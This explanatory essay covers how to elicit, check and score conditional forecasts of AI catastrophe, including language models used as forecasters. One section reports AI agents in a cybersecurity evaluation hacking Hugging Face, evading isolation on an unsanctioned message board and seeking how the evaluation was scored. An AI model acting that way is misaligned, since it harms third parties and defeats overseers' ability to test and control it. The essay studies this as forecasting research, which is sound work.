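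McCaslin and colleagues tested how much their rankings of single cruxes depended on who took part by repeatedly drawing new samples from their respondents. The question about AI deaths had the highest average score and beat the other long-range questions in 67% of these comparisons. The question about shutting down a power-seeking AI had a quarter of that average score but won 87% of its comparisons. A researcher choosing cruxes for a larger study would have reason to prefer the second question.

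Asking the same seven people again would help less than recruiting more people. People's answers differ because of both real disagreement and each person's inconsistency, and averaging repeated answers reduces only the inconsistency. If inconsistency accounts for half the variance, averaging two rounds cuts the standard error by 13%. But a second round would show how inconsistent people are, which no study of AI scenarios has yet measured.

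### Asking for dependence in different ways

Researchers could also look for a question that people answer more consistently. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) compared six ways of asking how strongly two quantities are related. Simply asking for the correlation gave the most accurate and least variable answers, and people found it easier than the alternatives. Clemen and Reilly (1999) had acknowledged that reliable estimates of correlation might seem a lot to ask of experts.

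*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), a review of this literature, reports that the participants were MBA students with some statistical training, and that the pairs included height and weight, and individual shares and stock indices. Conditional probabilities came fourth out of six for accuracy and were among the worst for coherence. Joint probabilities were the least accurate, and they often implied correlations outside the possible range. Studies of AI risk rely almost entirely on these two formats.

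Switching to correlations wouldn't be a simple fix, because AI catastrophes and wars are rare yes/no events. Take the forecaster from the first table, who gave war 20%, an AI catastrophe 5% and both together 3%. For events like these, the correlation is the joint probability minus its value under independence, divided by √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95):

(3% − 1%) ÷ 8.7% = 0.23

The correlation sounds weak, although the forecaster thinks catastrophe is six times as likely with a war as without one. With these marginal probabilities, the correlation can only be between −0.11 and 0.46. A forecaster who thought the two events were closely linked and answered 0.7 would contradict their own probabilities. People who can judge the correlation between height and weight may have no useful intuition about this scale.

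The experimental evidence is also mixed. Werner and colleagues cite other researchers who regard direct estimates of correlation as unreliable, including two who found that even trained statisticians struggled with a scatterplot in front of them. In another experiment, participants used a simulation to learn how three made-up causes gave an unknown rock anti-gravity. Their direct estimates of conditional probabilities were the least accurate. They did better when they estimated the effect of each cause with the other two absent and a formula calculated the effects of combinations. The formula was a version of noisy-OR, so the method can't reveal whether people think two dangers interact.

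A more promising result is that the layout of the question can help. One pair of researchers found that people gave incoherent conditional probabilities but performed much better when given a table of joint probabilities to fill in. The scenario spreadsheet resembles such a table.

### Two common mistakes with conditional probabilities

People asked for the probability of an outcome given a condition sometimes give the probability of the condition given the outcome. Werner and colleagues call this the confusion of the inverse. For the forecaster in the first table, the chance of an AI catastrophe given war is 15%, and the chance of war given a catastrophe is 60%. Mixing them up would make war look four times as dangerous as the forecaster believes it is. A coherence check would catch this mistake, because a 20% chance of war and a 60% chance of catastrophe given war imply at least a 12% chance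 of catastrophe, more than the forecaster's overall 5%. The check would often miss the mistake when the two events are about equally likely, but the two conditional probabilities are then also close together, so the error is small.

People also tend to overestimate the chance that two events both happen. McCaslin and colleagues saw this in their survey, where forecasters often began with conditional answers that made extinction and the crux together more likely than extinction alone. A small overestimate can pass the check and still distort how much one event appears to change the risk of the other. If the forecaster in the first table says 4% for war and catastrophe together instead of 3%, and keeps the marginal probabilities the same, the risk given war rises from 15% to 20% and the risk without war falls from 2.5% to 1.25%. War then appears to multiply the risk by 16 instead of 6.

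One defence is to ask the same person the same question in more than one way. Clemen and colleagues found that averaging a person's answers from several methods could improve accuracy, and Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that adding either methods or experts helped, with diminishing returns. A survey on war and AI could ask for a pair of conditional probabilities on one page and a joint probability on another, then compare them. Averaging would reduce mistakes specific to one format, but not mistakes that affect both, such as picturing the wrong kind of war.

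### Answer scales for very small risks

The largest known effect of format comes from the survey of college graduates that accompanied the 2022 tournament. The researchers first asked for percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the X in "1 in X", after reading ten examples that ranged from a coin toss to the chance that a newborn becomes president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell 600,000-fold, from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

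The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so it isn't clear which change mattered more. People who see several tiny probabilities may take them as a hint about the expected size of the answer. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing the same examples as percentages, including 0.00001% for the president example.

The ratio between the answers changed little. Members of the public gave a median probability of extinction from any cause that was 2.5 times their median for extinction caused by AI in the first format, and twice that median in the second. Neither question was conditional. But if conditional answers behave the same way, a study could report a fairly stable relative risk even though its percentages depended heavily on the question format. An additive interaction would shrink along with the percentages.

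The form also has to accept fractions of a percent. In the 2023 project, the sceptics' medians implied a 0.20% chance of an AI catastrophe with a long declared war and 0.12% without one. On a form that accepted only whole percentages, both would have been rounded to 0%, and war would have appeared to make no difference.

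## Scoring the forecasts and judging the forecasters

Metaculus voids the half of a conditional pair whose condition fails, so a forecaster who gives war a 5% chance expects a 95% chance that the wartime forecast will be voided. If a forecast assumes both that a war happens and that an AI system escapes, and each has an independent 5% chance, the chance that it will be voided is 99.75%.

### What void conditions do to incentives

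Rare conditions make interactions especially hard to score, because an interaction depends on all four cells of a table. Suppose researchers collected 1,000 tables with these probabilities, each about a different pair of events. Each table would have an outcome in only one cell. Neither event would happen in about 902 tables, exactly one would happen in 95, and both would happen in two or three. Metaculus notes that scores measure a forecaster's skill better as they accumulate over many questions and a long time. Getting ten scored forecasts for the cell with both events would take about 4,000 tables.

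The scoring still gives forecasters no reason to lie, because a void question scores the same whatever they answered, but it gives them much less reason to work hard. Suppose someone would answer 5% without research and 15%, the correct answer, after a day's research. Under a logarithmic score, the research raises their expected score by 0.07 if the question is certain to count, by 0.0035 if it depends on one 5% condition, and by 0.00018 if it depends on two. The expected penalty for exaggerating shrinks by the same factors, so a forecaster who wants to make war look dangerous can exaggerate with little effect on their expected score.

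Betting markets have a similar problem. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they have been slow to try conditional questions because they have to refund everyone if the condition fails, and because sports betting attracts more customers. A trader who expects to make 10 cents on the dollar if a condition with a 5% chance holds expects only half a cent per dollar overall, and can't use the money for anything else in the meantime.

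### Forecasts that cannot pay out

Extinction questions do give forecasters a reason to lie. Suppose someone believes that extinction has probability *p* and reports *q*. They will only ever collect a score if humanity survives, so the score they can expect to collect is:

(1 − *p*) × log(1 − *q*)

This is highest when *q* is zero, whatever *p* is. A conditional forecast of extinction has the same defect, even if the condition comes true.

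A market wouldn't correct the error. If "yes" on extinction by 2100 trades at 20 cents, someone certain of survival can buy "no" for 80 cents and receive a dollar in about 73 years, a return of 0.3% a year. Someone who expects extinction can profit only by reselling before it happens.

In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scores over the more common Brier score, which is based on squared errors. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance gets a penalty of 1.996 under their version of the Brier score, and one who gave it a 1% chance gets 1.960, which is almost the same. The logarithmic penalties are 6.9 and 4.6, and the penalty for a forecast of 0% is infinite. This is a good reason to use logarithmic scores for catastrophes that leave survivors, but after extinction no one would be left to score the forecasts.

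Some people would penalize underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates. Karger and colleagues reject this because it would reward exaggeration and make the forecasts less credible. They would rather have policymakers account for the higher stakes when deciding what to do.

Even when long-range forecasts can be scored, a single event can change which group scores better. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1997 about the following 25 years. Experts on the spread of nuclear weapons had given nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, and non-experts had given it 13%. No nuclear war occurred, so the experts had the lower average logarithmic penalty on the 10-year and 25-year questions, 0.09 compared with 0.21. If one had broken out by 2007, the experts would have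 had the higher penalty, 3.21 compared with 2.63. The absence of war also does not show that the experts were right, because even a true risk of 5% a year would have left a 28% chance of 25 years without one.

### Scoring nearer events

One substitute is to score people on cruxes that resolve within a few years. The strongest objection is that this doesn't test the link between the crux and the ultimate question. Two people who give a crux a 20% chance of resolving yes get the same score, even if one thinks a yes would raise the risk of extinction to 30% and the other thinks it would make no difference.

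Karger and colleagues suggest using clusters of early indicators, each closely related to the distant outcome but not to the other indicators. A cluster is less noisy than a single event, but someone still has to judge how each indicator relates to the outcome, and scoring the forecasts doesn't test that judgment. They argue more convincingly that policymakers may not need distant forecasts, citing economic models in which decision-makers can often rely on short-range forecasts if they can adjust policy as evidence arrives. This works only if the danger grows gradually enough to leave time for adjustment.

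Some evidence suggests that skill at short-range forecasting can extend to longer-range forecasts. In Tetlock and colleagues' data, experts on nuclear weapons beat educated non-experts at predicting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, over both five and 25 years. Experts on border changes and secession had no such advantage in their own field. The researchers also chose questions about things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance.

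### Paying people to predict each other

Researchers can pay forecasters immediately if they score them against another group's forecast. In reciprocal scoring, they divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and reward each person for getting close to the other team's median. Payment doesn't depend on whether the events happen, so researchers can pay for forecasts about war and an AI escape together as soon as they can for forecasts about war alone.

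Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing might coordinate on a lazy answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) gives the example of three forecasters who win a prize if they give the same figure for pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all write zero, and none of them would gain by changing their answer. But if they know that one of them will do the research regardless, and that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, the other two should do it as well.

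For AI risk, the second assumption is false. In the 2022 tournament, the two sides argued for four months without converging. A worried forecaster who believes 20%, and expects the other team to consist mostly of sceptics, would maximise their reward by reporting something well below 1%. The organisers can mix the teams and keep membership secret, but then each person does best by guessing the average opinion. Karger and colleagues' 2022 proposal partly addresses this by asking each person for their own forecast as well as their prediction of the other team's. A large gap between the two answers would show that the reward was leading people to report forecasts they didn't believe, though their own forecasts would again go unrewarded.

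The method did well in a test on questions that resolved quickly. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants predicted ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases, less than a month ahead. One group competed for accuracy, a second competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.40), and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, the second group did slightly worse than the first (p = 0.03). However, the superforecasters were competing for accuracy, which gave the people predicting them an indirect incentive to forecast the real outcome. On questions about extinction, nobody on either team has that incentive.

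A second study applied the method to pandemic policy in summer 2020. Two teams of about a dozen forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The researchers asked them to suppose that each policy took effect immediately, so they didn't have to consider what its adoption would reveal about the pandemic. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But their median forecast for deaths in 2020, without any new policy, was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. As the 2022 proposal acknowledges, teams may agree only because they share a misconception. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average.

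This study also produced an interaction estimate with money at stake for the forecasters. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save over 40,000 lives in 2020, which was less than the sum of the three measures' separate effects. That is a negative interaction on the additive scale. It makes sense because staying at home prevents fewer infections if people already wear masks when they meet. The same design could work for AI risk, and would at least reward people for thinking about every cell of the table.

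### Checking predicted updates

A conditional forecast is also a prediction of what the forecaster will believe if the condition is met. Someone who puts U at 2%, and at 5% if a crux happens, should answer about 5% when it does. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival camps in a dispute state in advance how far a given result would change their minds. Reviewers would give the worst marks to people who later refused to update and gave no testable reason. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as their questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters update as they had expected to.

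Such a check can show whether a conditional forecast describes how a person will actually respond to evidence, which matters to anyone who plans to use cruxes as warning signs. It doesn't show whether the person's estimate is right, since someone who predicts 5% and later answers 5% passes even if the best estimate is 0.01%.

The check is also hard to run because forecasters will see much other news between 2023 and 2030 that could justifiably change their minds. Researchers could reduce this problem by repeating the conditional question every few months and comparing the last answer before the crux is resolved with the first one after. Some of the remaining difference would be ordinary inconsistency, so the panel would have to be large.

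Karger and colleagues also mention a check for excess volatility that works even if the crux never happens. For a coherent forecaster, the squared changes in a probability *p* should on average add up to the fall in *p* × (1 − *p*), a measure of the remaining uncertainty. If someone moves from 10% to 20% and back again, twice, the squares of the four changes add up to 0.04, but the uncertainty hasn't fallen from its starting value of 0.09. One person might do this for good reasons, but a whole panel that did it would be reacting to noise. Someone who never changes their answer passes the check, because both quantities are zero.

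### The Hugging Face break-in

It can be hard to decide whether a crux has happened, as a recent break-in shows. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August 2026, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

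In its short form, McCaslin and colleagues' crux on power-seeking resolves yes if, by 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI costing more than $5 million after it shows power-seeking behaviour. Its examples of such behaviour include hacking, infiltrating key systems, acquiring significant resources and manipulating humans.

The break-in was plainly hacking, but it is less clear whether it involved deception, because agents that use a forbidden message board are evading their isolation without necessarily manipulating anyone. The developer's response is harder to judge. Stopping an evaluation ends some running copies of a model, each costing far less than $5 million, but the model itself may remain in use. A strict judge might require an attempt to disable the model, while a lenient one might accept stopping the evaluation.

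Forecasters who raised their estimate of extinction for this crux may also have pictured a different system, perhaps one trying to gain money or weapons. If they responded less strongly to agents that sought their own scores, it would be unfair to accuse them of not updating as they had said they would. Anyone checking predicted updates therefore needs to record what forecasters imagined when they made the forecast.

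The crux with a 2050 deadline could resolve yes at any time, but it can't resolve no until then. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 cruxes a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and ten have happened by late 2026. Every crux resolved so far has resolved yes, so the forecasts look far too low, even though 20% may have been exactly right.

### Track records on the pace of AI

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute assessed the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes. Four of them concerned AI's performance in tests, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

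| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| **The observed score on MATH (competition problems)** | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| **The observed score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects)** | 25% | 7.2% |
| **The observed score on QuALITY (questions about long texts)** | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| **Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025** | 8.6% | 2.3% |
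| **Average** | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But the same improvement in language models lay behind all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

The experts' advantage on AI may also reflect a general habit of expecting technology to change quickly. The same habit made their forecasts about green technology less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Across all the resolved questions, neither individual experts nor individual superforecasters beat a simple rule of predicting no change.

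Later forecasts of AI progress were also often too low. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

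The largest miss was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top forecasters still gave it only a 5% chance of happening that year.

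Todd's review compares selected forecasts without formally scoring them, and it has the same problem with deadlines as the cruxes. By October, a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have proved too low, but hardly any could have proved too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high.

Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against a result of 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Todd also reports becoming more accurate after correcting two mistakes, including doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would continue. People can learn from this kind of feedback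 within a year, but they get none on forecasts of extinction.

### What errors about pace imply for risk

Underestimating AI progress distorts a forecaster's estimate of the overall risk even if their conditional forecasts are correct. Suppose someone gives a dangerous AI capability a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, and puts U at 5% if it arrives and 0.5% if it doesn't. Their overall forecast is 0.95%. If they had given the capability a 20% chance, their overall forecast would have been 1.4%. Once the capability arrives, their forecast should rise to 5%, but its arrival doesn't show whether 5% was right. The superforecasters' poor record on benchmarks is therefore a reason to distrust their forecasts of when capabilities will arrive, but it doesn't show that the worried experts are right about what happens once they do.

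The few available results on the effects of AI capabilities point partly the other way. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by now, even though AI became more capable than they expected. Someone who had known in early 2025 how capable AI would be might well have predicted more disruption. This is weak evidence that people overestimate how quickly capabilities change the world. The evidence is even weaker for catastrophes, because a misaligned system might do great harm before most businesses have learned to use it.

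The same distinction applies to interactions. The invented forecaster with an interaction term of 4 points gave war a 20% chance and an AI escape an independent 10% chance, so the interaction added 0.08 points to the total risk. If faster progress raises the chance of an escape to 30%, the interaction term stays at 4 points, but the interaction now adds 0.24 points and the total risk rises from 1.78% to 2.54%.

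The expected pace of AI progress can change the conditional forecasts too, if the condition covers a long period. Suppose a forecaster is asked how likely extinction is if an AI escapes by 2050. They think an escape before 2030, when safeguards are immature, would have an 8% chance of leading to extinction, and a later one would have a 2% chance. If they think there is an 80% chance that the escape would come late, they should answer 3.2%. If recent progress persuades them that early and late escapes are equally likely, they should answer 5%, even though their estimates of the risk from each haven't changed.

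## Language models as conditional forecasters

The sixteen-scenario spreadsheet seemed too laborious to give to experts, but a language model can fill in such a table in minutes, then repeat it with the questions reworded. In the early rounds of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares AI and human forecasters, each model gave about 11,250 probabilities within 24 hours. Ten yes/no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human survey, but Alexander points out that using an AI forecaster for them would only cost somewhat more money.

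### Accuracy on ordinary questions

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Half of each system's score comes from questions generated from data series, such as share prices and counts of riots, and half from questions on forecasting platforms and betting markets. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

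This happened earlier than most people expected. In autumn 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger projected parity in November 2026 by extrapolation (*How well can large language models predict the future?*). In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to pass the benchmark by 2028 (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*).

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects mainly that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, so the institute has to compare people and machines that answered different questions. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. A contest on Metaculus avoids the problem by asking people and bots the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional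 forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a negligible margin (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals did better than every individual bot.

### Questions about two events

The parity result covers single events, but ForecastBench used to include pairs as well. In the original *ForecastBench* paper (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), half of the 1,000 questions in each round combined two single questions from the same source, and models had to give a probability for each of the four combinations of yes and no. People answered only the single questions, so the researchers scored them on the pairs by multiplying their separate answers, as if every pair of events were independent.

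The table shows average squared errors (lower is better). The second column covers the single questions and the pairs together:

| | Single questions | Singles and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Superforecasters** | 0.096 | 0.076 |
| **Public** | 0.121 | 0.096 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 0.122 | 0.131 |

Scores should improve when pairs are included. Someone who knows nothing scores 0.25 by answering 50% to single questions, and 0.1875 by giving 25% to each combination. The human scores did improve, but Claude's got worse. Claude was about as accurate as the public on single questions, so it would probably have scored close to 0.096 if it had multiplied its answers to those questions. It therefore had a more basic problem than failing to notice which events were related.

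That was a 2024 model, and the benchmark no longer seems to test this ability. Bastani and colleagues describe a redesigned version with 500 questions per round, all about single events. The institute tested conditional questions separately around late 2025. According to Alexander, the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, apparently because they partly misinterpreted what a conditional question means.

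### Incoherence as a betting profit

Researchers have been checking language models for contradictions since at least 2023, when Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found early models giving impossible forecasts of sports records. Paleka and colleagues then proposed using such checks to evaluate forecasters before any question resolves. They found that more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, according to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026).

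Paleka and colleagues tested selected rules of probability. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses a measure that covers every rule connecting a given set of events. It treats the model's probabilities as prices for bets and calculates how much a bettor could be certain of winning. A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and one exists only if the probabilities are incoherent.

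Suppose a model gives a 3% chance to an AI catastrophe with a war, 2% to one without a war, and 8% to a catastrophe overall. For each event, a contract pays $1 if the event happens. A bettor buys the first two contracts for 3 cents and 2 cents and sells the third for 8 cents. The bettor keeps 3 cents in every case, because one of the first two contracts covers any payment owed on the third. Andrews and Sarkar divide this profit by the total stake, here $3, to get 0.01. This is also the smallest adjustment that makes the three answers coherent, with each moving by 1 percentage point, to 4%, 3% and 7%.

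In the experiment, the models saw a stock's previous 60 daily returns and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four ranges and their combinations gave 14 events. The models answered each question in a separate session, without access to their other answers. Across 100 cases, the guaranteed profit averaged 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of 15 models, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. To be coherent, some of Mistral's answers would have had to move by about 20 percentage points. Accuracy varied much less between models, though the more coherent ones were generally more accurate.

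### What joint events added

In another version, the researchers gave GPT-OSS-120B the returns of two stocks. It estimated the probabilities of the 14 events for each stock and then of the 16 joint events, such as both stocks falling sharply on the same day. Including the joint answers raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024 on average, more than the average guaranteed profit for a single stock in the main experiment.

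Part of that was inevitable, because the measure can only stay the same or rise when events are added. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of equal size, each with four single events and four joint ones. In a "linked" set, the probabilities of the four joint events had to add up to the probability of one of the single events. In a "dispersed" set, the joint events came from different parts of the table, and their probabilities didn't complete any such sum. The profit was 0.0010 higher for linked sets across two stocks, and 0.0021 higher in a similar test across two days.

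The linked sets contain one more equation that the answers can break. The comparison shows that the joint answers often didn't match the single ones, and that a check has to include complete sums to detect this. It doesn't show that the model became more erratic when events were related, because each question was asked alone, with nothing to indicate which kind of set it would be in.

Averaging repeated answers helped little because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time. Asking about all 14 events for one stock in a single prompt worked far better, reducing the profit almost to zero. That is encouraging for scenario tables, which a model can also complete in one prompt, but the single-prompt test didn't include joint events. A model could also produce a coherent table by multiplying separate probabilities, which would treat every pair of events as independent.

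### Why small mismatches matter for interactions

An error the size of the average profit, 0.002, is harmless in a forecast of tomorrow's share price, but it can be as large as the probability of a rare combination of events. The invented forecaster from earlier sections gave war a 20% chance, an AI escape an independent 10% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if both happen, so the probability of all three is 0.2%. If a model's estimate of that probability is off by up to 0.2 percentage points, it can be anywhere from 0% to 0.4%, and the risk of extinction given war and an escape can be anywhere from 0% to 20%. With the other three risks unchanged, the interaction term could then be anywhere from −6 to +14 points, compared with the forecaster's own figure of +4.

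Models may make smaller absolute errors on smaller probabilities, so this range could be too wide. The stock events were mostly far more likely than 0.2%, so the experiment doesn't show how large the errors are at probabilities that low. A researcher could avoid the division by asking the model directly for the risk given both events, but without the joint probabilities, they couldn't check that answer against the rest of the table.

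### Revising related answers together

Yuan and colleagues tried to remove contradictions without losing accuracy. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model takes a question and writes related ones: its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series in which each event implies the next. For a question about whether a candidate will win by 5% of the vote, the series might include winning by 1%.
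2. A forecaster built on GPT-5.1 searches the web and answers every question separately, giving its reasons.
3. A smaller model reads all the answers and reasons together and revises each probability.

The researchers trained the smaller model with a score that gave roughly equal weight to accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. They then tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. The table compares it with some simpler methods. Every figure is a change from the original forecasts, so negative numbers are better:

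| Method | Squared error | Totals that miss 100% | Wrongly ordered probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained model** | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| **Average of ten runs** | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| **Nearest consistent answers** | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| **Model without special training** | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The method in the last row removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model's advantage came mostly from reading the reasons behind the forecasts. Without them, its improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. If one forecast is based on a recent opinion poll and a related one doesn't account for it, the reasons show which deserves more weight. Adjusting the forecasts to the nearest consistent numbers doesn't use this information.

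The percentages make the revised forecasts seem more consistent than they are. The square roots of the published errors give a rough idea of the remaining gaps. When exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, the probabilities should have added up to 100%. The original ones typically missed that total by about 47 percentage points, and the revised ones still missed it by about 15.

The groups also consisted of variants of one question, such as different margins of victory in the same election. None tested whether a model's forecasts for war, for an AI catastrophe and for both together are consistent. The same rules could cover that case, since exactly one of three outcomes must happen: a war with a catastrophe, a war without one, or no war. But the training used questions with known outcomes to make the revisions accurate as well as consistent. Questions about extinction have no known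 outcomes, so the revising model would have to rely on what it learned from elections and share prices.

### From stock returns to AI catastrophes

One reason to doubt that skill on ordinary questions carries over to AI catastrophes is that market questions come with a price. In the version of ForecastBench that supplied prices, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters the benchmark had tested by August 2026 reliably beat the price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

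Manifold's markets give contradictory probabilities of extinction caused by AI, and Metaculus has only a few forecasts. A model that searches the web can find these, along with the medians from the 2022 tournament, and may mostly repeat them. If so, agreement between models and superforecasters on such questions would be poor evidence that either is right.

Distance in time may be another problem. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, on the condition that the company was still listed. The guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the figure for the next day. Because these questions were conditional and about the far future, they resemble questions about AI risk more closely than the others do. It isn't clear how much the condition, the delay and the longer prompt each contributed to the increase.

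How far a model's forecasts can be trusted also depends on the subject. According to Alexander, AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, just as human superforecasters have. A question about how likely a dangerous capability is by 2030 therefore falls in the field where a model's record is weakest. A model's answers about extinction from AI may also reflect how its developer trained it to talk about AI, which is much less of a concern with share prices.

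The betting measure would also work for questions about AI catastrophes, which neither Andrews and Sarkar nor Yuan and colleagues asked, because it doesn't need outcomes. A researcher could ask a model, in separate sessions, about war, an escape and extinction, and about each combination of the three, then calculate the guaranteed profit. If the answers were badly incoherent, there would be little point in calculating an interaction from them. Good coherence alone wouldn't make the estimate reliable, for the same reason as with human forecasters.

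### Repeated samples and independent opinions

A thousand answers from one model are not a thousand opinions. If the errors in separate runs have a correlation of *r*, then *n* runs are worth this many independent forecasts:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the errors in a model's runs have a correlation of 0.9, a thousand runs provide about as much information as 1.1 independent forecasts. Seven people whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 would provide as much as 2.5. Both correlations are invented, but a model that repeats its answer 95% of the time clearly has a correlation near the top of the possible range. A researcher who got an interaction term of +4 points from nearly every run would calculate a tiny standard error, which would measure only how repeatable the model is.

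Runs differ more when the model searches for its own evidence. In Yuan and colleagues' study, the average of ten runs was 6.6% more accurate than the original forecasts, probably in part because the runs didn't all find the same articles. Averaging wouldn't correct an error that every run shares, such as a mistaken view of how governments at war would treat AI safety.

Stable answers should also stay the same when the wording changes in irrelevant ways, which high repeatability doesn't guarantee. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to their prompts, for example that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Both made the answers less coherent. Incoherence rose most when the note said that the person's gut feeling was "around 70%" or expressed optimism. In some cases, irrelevant details increased incoherence tenfold. Prompts about AI risk are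 rarely neutral in tone, so a survey of models should vary the wording and report how much the interaction term changes.

Using different models should make the forecasts more independent, though by how much is uncertain. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) studied 12 models from four families. They used the models' internal activity to estimate how strongly each model supported one statement when another was assumed. The statements were about settled matters, such as which country a city is in. After allowing for how strongly each model supported a statement with nothing else assumed, they found that in 99% of the pairs of models, beliefs that were fragile in one model tended to be fragile in the other. The correlations were modest, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31, and some of the agreement may come from the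 shared questions and measurement method. If forecasts behave similarly, a second model adds some information, but less than an independent forecast would.

Adding many more models can make the combined forecast worse. In the Metaculus contest, a team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question. No bot has a track record on human extinction from AI that could be used to choose the best ten for that question.

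### Testing conditional forecasts directly

According to Alexander, companies such as FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already sell conditional forecasts by AI as a standard feature. The researchers Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters on such questions, and wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average intelligent person. They expected it to improve gradually. A new benchmark was due to give a better measure within a few months.

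The Forecasting Research Institute is also testing models on Freeciv, a free strategy game based on *Civilization*. Researchers can repeatedly load a saved game, change one thing and play on, so they can measure what the change causes as well as what tends to accompany it. To measure an interaction, they could play from the same saved game many times with only a war, only a plague, both or neither, and count how often a civilisation collapses. They could then compare the model's forecasts with the actual results in each of the four cases.
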